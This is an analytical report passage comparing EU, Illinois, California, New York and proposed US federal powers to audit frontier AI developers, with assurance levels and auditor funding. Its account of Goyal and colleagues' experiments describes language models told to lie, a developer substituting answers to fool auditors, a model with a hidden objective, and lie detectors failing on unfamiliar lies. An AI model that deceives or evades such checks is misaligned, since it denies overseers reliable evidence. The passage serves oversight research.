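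The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could see which dangerous requests the evaluators tried and prepare the model for them.

With this access, evaluators could rerun the hypothetical developer's test themselves. METR and Redwood had no comparable access when they studied the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI set the terms.

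The Commission chooses its own experts. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with the provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with that provider or another over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But the organisations that know frontier developers' systems best, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with those developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experts who know the systems well and experts who are more independent of the developers.

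### Fines, but no power to enter offices

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

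The Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026, and that month it issued its first binding information requests, using its power under Article 91. These requests rely on the provider to search its own files, as Japan's NRA relied on Chubu Electric in 2025.

Nothing in Articles 91 and 92 or the new procedural rules lets the Commission enter a model developer's offices or interview its staff. The regulation's "internal access" concerns the model and the systems around it. Before an evaluation, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the access and sets a deadline, so the evaluation cannot come as a complete surprise.

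The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission enter a very large platform's premises, copy its records and ask staff to explain its algorithms. The absence of similar powers over AI models therefore looks like a choice, though lawmakers may have thought that the evidence about a model would be digital. Much of it is, but at Hamaoka staff gave their contractor instructions in meetings, and a request for documents could not have recovered what they said there.

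The Commission might be able to use its powers over a developer's products to inspect the developer. As adopted in 2024, Article 75 gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over any AI system, such as a chatbot, whose provider also made the underlying model. Those powers include unannounced visits to business premises. But such a visit would concern the rules for the finished product, and it is unclear how far inspectors could use it to examine the developer's claims about the model.

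The procedural rules also do not require anyone to publish an evaluation's findings, and they protect business secrets in the Commission's files. The public may therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from one of METR's voluntary reviews.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk. They also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models.

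The commitment to outside testing has two exceptions. A signatory can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating every test would waste scarce expertise. But the signatory initially decides whether either exception applies, and it also chooses the evaluator.

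Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that did not sign still has the same legal duties, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 in either case.

### Illinois will require an audit from 2028

Illinois has gone further than any other US state. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its audits become compulsory in January 2028.

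Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. This requirement applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The safety framework section requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it and report on each new model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

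The ban on misleading statements could make the audit much stronger than a check of procedure. An auditor of the hypothetical developer would have to consider whether a published failure rate of 0.2% was misleading, which would be hard to do without seeing the log of all 1,200 trials. But an auditor could read the duty narrowly, confirm that the company had published every required document on time, and report that it had "substantially complied".

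The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The Act does not specify who decides what is necessary. It also does not mention interviews or access to the model, though an auditor could argue that the work is impossible without them. The developer can require the auditor to read documents at the developer's offices and can restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, an auditor would struggle to compare this year's log with last year's. Reviewers noticed the altered descriptions of rock at Tsuruga 2 through this kind of comparison.

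The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and employ or contract people with technical expertise in frontier safety. These rules would prevent the most obvious deals for a favorable audit, but they do not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same company or require anyone to recheck a sample of the work. Gujarat limited an auditor's term, and its auditors still reported most violations as compliance.

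The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether running a joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing it.

### Who sees the Illinois audit report

The auditor's report must cover any material departures from the Act, the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls and the information the auditor reviewed. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

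The state receives the same redacted report. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. This is odd, because the Act's drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted audit reports and working papers. They exempted any that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general could probably seek the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

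California's legislature tried to address this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo yearly audits and to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The first audit duty to become law in the United States, two years later, is weaker than SB 1047 on this point.

The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can be penalized for failing to have the audit done, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. The Act does not list refusing the auditor a record as a separate violation. The state could argue that an audit without the record was not the audit the Act requires, but an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has little reason to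 raise the issue.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of about that size is around 15 times as large, and the gap widens for bigger companies because the EU's limit rises with revenue.

### California regulates disclosure and auditors

SB 53, which California passed the year after the veto, does not require audits. An early version required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state receives reports of serious incidents and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

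SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Unlike the NRC's accuracy rule, the ban does not cover records that a developer only keeps, so a misleading internal test report would not violate it unless the company relied on the report in a statement.

SB 53 also doesn't give the state a routine right to read drafts and internal messages, such as those that might settle the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general can use ordinary investigative powers such as subpoenas, but these work better for examining a suspected violation than for finding one.

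Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. An early version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Neither measure requires developers to undergo an audit, but both could help if a later law does, because the state would have some way to identify competent auditors.

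Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 raises the possibility of placing verifiers on site at AI companies. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but would normally need a statute to make a private company admit verifiers. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor can revoke the order.

### New York receives the developer's own account

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the act, like SB 53, does not require independent audits. The state can demand confidential summaries of risk from internal use, a statement identifying the developer and its owners, and reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

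The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger in that it would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The state then amended the act to follow California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as sharing one regulatory template. New York officials will mostly read what a developer has written for them, with no routine way to check it against the underlying evidence.

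Illinois also requires large developers to register, and forbids them to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It did not make access for inspectors a condition of registration. A legislature could do so, as it is for a reactor licence, though courts might be less willing to infer consent to inspection from a registration form than from a licence.

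### The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, is the most detailed U.S. proposal for outside checks. It would create two levels of checks, both under a new Department of Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security.

The bill would require a large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a company that spends heavily but earns little, which the Illinois revenue test could miss. Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois law almost word for word, including the developer's choice of auditor and the limits on note-taking. But the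 bill adds access to "records, personnel, systems", so an auditor could insist on speaking to staff. Refusing access would itself break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

The bill is unclear about who would see the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general only a redacted copy. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version, and this seems to include the audit report. Congress would need to resolve this, because it determines whether the bill shares the main weakness of the Illinois law.

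The second level applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess both whether the developer had followed its framework and safeguards and whether they were adequate. It would also examine risks from models the developer uses only internally.

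An assessment would proceed as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore cannot hold back or soften an unwelcome finding before the government sees it.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any weaknesses.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
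4. The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion within 30 days of receiving the report, and publishes a redacted version of the report itself.

The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to report any material limit on what it saw. The bill would require the developer's confidentiality rules to be "narrowly tailored", a condition it does not attach to the yearly audits. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could demand the full report and its supporting materials. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much from the public version, the Under Secretary could compare that version with the original.

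The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Among these laws and bills, this power is the closest to the unannounced rechecks that improved audits in Gujarat, though the bill does not require rechecking a random sample.

Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. To counter the incentive this gives verifiers to be lenient, the Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard for managing catastrophic risk. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, which gives it a good reason to document problems. But the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Immunity may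 be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only person who can punish careless work.

The standard is also rather loose, because a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could defend a large risk by predicting very large benefits, and a verifier would find that prediction much harder to check than a test log.

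If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. Breaking a suspension order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

### Objections to the bill and its prospects

Most of the opposition has been to the bill's limits on state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, as saying that the June draft from which the bill developed "replaces a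 state floor with a federal ceiling". Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, also rejects a federal ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The federal audit clause is stronger than the Illinois one in several ways, so replacing the Illinois clause with it would not by itself weaken audits. The greater risk is that states could not respond if the federal system worked badly. For instance, if few organisations qualified for licences, the largest developers might wait years for their first assessment, because the duty to be assessed begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses a verifier that can take new clients.

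On 19 November Trahan's office released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the text was still unpublished. The revision answers the main objection but makes the bill less appealing to companies that want a single national standard. OpenAI has supported the bill only in part. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising it.

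As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, suggest that states may move faster. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the first yearly audits would not be due until 2028, about when they begin in Illinois.

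### The powers side by side

The table leaves out SB 813, AB 1405 and California's executive order because none of them by itself requires a developer to submit to a check. It also leaves out the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

| Instrument | Documents | Premises | Interviews | Model access | Who selects the auditor | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models (in force) | Commission can demand what it needs to assess compliance | No power of entry | No power | Up to employee level, including weights and code | Commission | No duty to publish evaluations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
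| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories send frameworks and model reports | No power of entry | No power | For outside evaluators | Developer | Summaries where needed | None of its own |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Auditor sees what is reasonably necessary; state gets redacted report | No power of entry; developer can require on-site review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
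| California SB 53 (in force) | Incident reports and risk summaries | No power of entry | No power | No power | No audit | Framework and model reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports, risk summaries and ownership statement | No power of entry | No power | No power | No audit | Framework and model reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditors and verifiers see unredacted records; officials can demand verifiers' evidence | No power of entry for officials | Auditors and verifiers get access to staff | Auditors and verifiers get access to systems | Developer; very large ones must use a licensed verifier | Summaries and redacted reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

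Different texts give the strongest powers to test models and the strongest powers to question people. The Commission can test a model as thoroughly as its developer can but cannot question the engineers. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could do both, but they would be private organisations hired by the developer.

### Which laws reach internal audit records

Whether anyone outside the hypothetical developer could read its internal auditor's suspicion about the discarded trials depends mostly on where the company operates.

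The Commission could ask for the audit report under Article 91 if it needed it to assess compliance. Sending the report through the company's own lawyers might protect it less than in the United States. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court held that legal privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in competition investigations. It is not yet clear whether the court would apply the same rule to AI developers.

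In Illinois, the outside auditor could probably read the internal audit, because the Act requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. State officials would see only what the outside auditor repeated and the developer did not redact. This may keep internal audits more candid than they would be if regulators routinely read them, but no one who can impose a penalty has a routine way to learn of a suspicion raised in one.

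Under the FRONTIER Act, both the yearly auditor and the licensed verifier could ask for the internal audit. If a verifier relied on the internal audit, the Under Secretary could obtain it as supporting material. Officials would have no similar right to the evidence behind the yearly audit of a developer below the very large tier. Neither the bill's access clauses nor the Illinois audit clause mentions attorney-client privilege, so developers would probably claim it.

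SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover published documents, incident reports and the developer's own summaries, but not its internal audit. None of the three state laws requires a developer to have an internal audit team.

Illinois forbids developers to punish safety staff for telling the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the Act. An internal auditor who assesses these risks would probably count as safety staff, and could report a suspected violation without waiting for an outside auditor to find it.

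## How much access should an AI inspector have, and who should appoint and pay the inspector?

A law that lets inspectors into an AI company also has to specify what they may examine. The European, Illinois and federal texts differ on this, and the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues provide a scale for comparing them. The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

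### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each level adds to the access of the levels below it. The costs are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API (the interface through which programs query it), with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states about itself |
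| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
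| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware and buildings, which several independent teams can visit at short notice | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, the best outside reviews reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first to reach that level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's embedded team at Anthropic now seems to have much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but the limits on its access to legally privileged material and model architecture keep it below AAL-3.

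By this measure, the EU's powers are uneven. The Commission can obtain a model's weights and source code, which is AAL-3 access. But it has no power to question engineers, whereas even an AAL-1 auditor interviews key staff.

### One claim at each level

The hypothetical developer's system card lists a safeguard failure rate of 0.2% of trials. An AAL-1 auditor could query the model but not read the test log, so the auditor might find a different rate in new trials and be unable to explain the difference. The auditor could also switch off the filters to see how much they reduce failures.

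At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads samples of its logs, partly to catch cherry-picked results. Whether the auditor catches them depends on the sampling. If the company had run 40 different tests and the auditor chose five at random, the chance of including this test would be 12.5%. If the auditor did choose it, a random draw of 30 trials from the full log would include at least one discarded trial more than 99% of the time, because discarded trials make up a sixth of that log. The auditor would have to draw from the full log, not from a copy that staff had tidied.

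An AAL-3 auditor would have every log, along with records of how the company uses its computing power. But 200 test trials would probably use too little computing power to stand out in those records, so the auditor would depend on the logs being complete. If staff had deleted the trials from the logs, the tamper-evident logs at AAL-4 should reveal the deletion.

A correct figure can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. The audited model might be safe while employees use a riskier one internally. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might still help with them when it can use software tools. A company might protect its public product well but secure its stored weights poorly. Even a small change to a filter could make the 0.2% figure wrong the day after it was measured.

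Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Developers change their systems so often that this could require almost constant re-auditing, and there is no agreement on how large a change must be before a conclusion lapses.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but were unsure of both dates.

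The main difficulty for an auditor at these levels is showing that nothing important is missing. An employee can disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers would help expose such acts. Technical methods could also check whether a company used its computing power the way it says it did, but they are not ready for the largest models. The auditor also has to keep its knowledge current, which requires years of monitoring.

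Secrecy makes inspection harder, because the evidence that would convince an outsider is often what a developer most needs to protect. A thief who obtained a model's weights, for example, could run the model without its safeguards. This risk is a serious objection to giving inspectors deep access, but it exists even without them. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even an ordinary API to extract training data or help train a rival model.

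The simplest ways to protect a company's secrets are background checks, company-issued laptops and rules that keep auditors on the premises. A company can also divide its secrets among several auditors, but they could all miss a problem that shows up only when someone compares two sets of records. Another proposal is to have an AI system summarise sensitive documents for the auditor, who would have to trust that the summary left nothing out.

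Cryptography may eventually offer something better. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. But it can prove only statements specified beforehand, and it still needs too much computing power for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a different system that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small models not in commercial use.

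Developers could also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do, and that disputes go to arbitration.

### What extra access achieves in experiments

If deep access is risky, it helps to know when an auditor can do without it. Goyal and colleagues studied this by varying model access, the number of queries and computing power together. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that performs the audit.

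The probe received only the model's answer at the lowest level of access. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with the layer nearest the answer. The probe's size, in parameters, represented the auditor's computing power.

| Task | Models tested | Queries or replies | Probe size | What mattered most |
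|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and computing power |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

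A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the fairness gap is 0.15. With moderately large probes, increasing the number of queries from the minimum to the maximum reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor with enough answers can already estimate it.

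In the second task, the developer was dishonest. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer returned the model's answer to a similar case that the model had decided the opposite way. A probe that saw only the answers did no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by how often a probe rated a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. The rate was 50% with answers alone. Adding the scores raised it by 8 percentage points on average. The hidden layer nearest the answer added another 6 points and the layer nearest the input added 5, but the layer between them added almost nothing. With full access, the average reached only about 69%, though it includes very small probes and probes with very few queries. Using more queries raised the rate, up to about 100 queries per model.

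This result raises doubts about inspections in which the developer runs the model and reports its answers. A developer could also fake the hidden layers, but it would be much harder to keep many layers consistent with a false answer.

The third task used replies from language models that had sometimes been told to lie. Access to the hidden layer nearest the answer improved detection by 13 points on average, and each deeper layer added a point or less. Extra data did not fully replace that first layer. Audits using 3,000 replies without it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 92% for audits using 100 replies with it. The best audits had both and reached 98%. The need for access also varied by model, since probes that read only the text scored 78% on Mistral and 91% on Gemma.

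These probes were much worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, average success fell from 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on to 67% on others. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the Llama and Mistral probes did about as well as chance. More training data often lowered success on unfamiliar lies, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the original lies. A very high laboratory score could therefore give an inspector false confidence in such a detector.

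The experiments do not show how much access an inspector needs at a frontier developer. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and the language models were open models whose replies came from an existing dataset. The researchers also knew the right answers, and their main charts show the best of 64 runs, which an inspector with one attempt might not match.

More importantly, they did not vary access to documents, test logs, staff or training data. The small benefit from access to deeper hidden layers therefore doesn't justify withholding a log, and access to more layers would not have shown why staff discarded the 200 trials. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

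The results support writing access rules for particular purposes. A regulator estimating a fairness gap could accept more queries instead of access to the model's internals. Extra queries would be a poor replacement for that access if the regulator suspected the developer of replacing the model's answers.

### A state inspectorate

Inspectors also need the skill to use this access and the freedom to report what they find. The table compares three ways to organise the work.

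| | State inspectorate | Private auditors under a public supervisor | Auditors whom the developer selects and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hard to recruit; can handle classified material | Can combine several specialist groups | Available now, but scarce |
| Independence | Strong from developers, weaker from politicians | Depends on who assigns and pays the auditor | Weak |
| Speed | Slow to build | Needs a law first, then can grow quickly | Fast |
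| Cost | Public budget or fees on developers | Audit fees plus the supervisor's budget | Least for the public |
| Risk of capture | One agency to influence | Companies may influence auditors or the supervisor | High, because the client can hire someone else |

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for public inspectors. It compares nine auditing regimes in areas such as aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Advanced AI may fit that description, though the paper acknowledges that the size of AI's risks is disputed.

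They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance, most security and simple benchmark results. This division seems sensible, but the comparison behind it describes how governments have organised audits and does not measure which arrangements work best. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting news search results to represent public concern.

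An inspectorate would need a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen gathering evidence about a single threat. They assumed an American industry worth $25 billion, and it has grown considerably since. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that organisations specialising in outside safety assessment had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. One new agency could therefore try to hire as many people as the whole field employed.

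The UK AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, shows that a government can recruit technical staff for this work. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could do this at scale or keep up with the technology, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Public inspectors can also be too lenient, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and a president or legislature can order them to inspect less.

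### Private auditors under a public supervisor

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors supervised by a body like the PCAOB. The supervisor would be a non-profit that could pay more than government salaries, and its standards would take effect only after government approval. It would accredit auditors, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation from the worst offenders. It could check their work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

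The PCAOB's record with financial auditors supports having a similar supervisor for AI auditors, but that supervisor would have fewer auditors to compare and less settled standards to apply. The companies and auditors it oversees might also gain influence over it. Brundage and colleagues would counter this by putting many outsiders on its board and letting several governments appoint members, though governments with different interests might then block one another's decisions.

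Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that would do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and also has a commercial interest as head of a firm that sells AI assurance. Their expertise is valuable, but a legislature should hear from people who would not profit from the new market.

California took a first step in September, when Governor Newsom signed its two measures on auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that he also asked experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate AI audit.

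### Auditors whom the developer selects and pays

This arrangement is the quickest to start because it needs no new agency, but it produced many false reports of compliance in Gujarat. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the auditor laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate.

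Disclosure rules and a ban on fees that depend on the result would help, but auditors would still want the next contract. Other professions treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a warning level for dependence on one client. An AI auditor would need at least ten clients to keep each at or below 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. The auditor could take other work to reduce its dependence, or the warning level could be higher, but that would protect independence less.

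A non-profit can refuse payment, as METR does, but then it needs donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, reproduced by Formosa Deportiva, 2026).

### Separating the payment from the choice

Developers can fund audits without choosing the auditors. For example, a regulator could collect a levy from developers and pay auditors from a common pool. Brundage and colleagues list this among several options and recommend none of them because the evidence is limited, but they require an outside source of payment for AAL-3.

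Paying auditors from a levy and having the supervisor assign them comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Assigning them entirely at random would be unwise in AI, since a biosecurity specialist may know little about hacking. The supervisor could choose at random among qualified auditors in each field, but some fields may have only one or two.

Insurers could also pay for inspections, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some insurers have begun to exclude harms from AI, and Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits ordinary operational risks better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers have little reason to pay for audits of catastrophic risks they don't cover.

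### Finding enough qualified auditors

Rules that protect auditors' independence make the shortage of auditors worse, because many experts have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees of developers do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. That keeps their knowledge available, although a lead auditor who understands less than the specialist may accept the specialist's view.

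Universities could supply more auditors. Graduate students and researchers already have many of the technical skills, and an accreditation programme could teach them the rest. Training takes time, though, and if a law requires more audits than qualified people can do, auditors will be under pressure to rush them.

Liability could also keep auditors away. A small non-profit might refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear that a developer would sue after a critical report. Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would reduce that fear. If the protection were too broad, people harmed by a model might be unable to recover damages from either the auditor or the developer, so Brundage and colleagues want it to be narrow and conditional.

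### Weak standards and false reassurance

Auditors need standards to audit against, but Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Detailed rules could quickly go out of date and turn an audit into a checklist, while very flexible rules would let a company look for an auditor who interprets them in its favor.

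Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose and update the methods. Auditors would record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing the results. If the hypothetical developer had done the same, a reviewer would know whether it set its rule for discarding trials before seeing the results. The remaining problem is who sets the goals. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These companies know the technology well, but they also benefit from standards they can easily meet.

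Even a careful audit can reassure people too much. The public often expects financial auditors to guarantee that there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Printing the assurance level on each AI audit report would help readers who understand the scale. Others might mistake "AAL-2" for a safety rating, so the report should also state in plain words what the auditor could not see. For the hypothetical developer, this might read: "We repeated five of the company's 40 tests and did not examine the other 35."

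### The burden on smaller developers

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in Illinois, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, plus staff time. For a start-up with $10 million in revenue, even an AAL-1 audit would cost 3% to 6%. Large developers could absorb these costs more easily, so a broad requirement might protect them from competition.

Revenue and computing thresholds spare most small companies, but they are imperfect measures of danger. For example, a small developer could build a model that performs poorly on general tests but is dangerous in biology. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers and letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. To grant an exemption safely, the regulator would need evidence about the model before any auditor had examined it, and most of that evidence would come from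 the developer.
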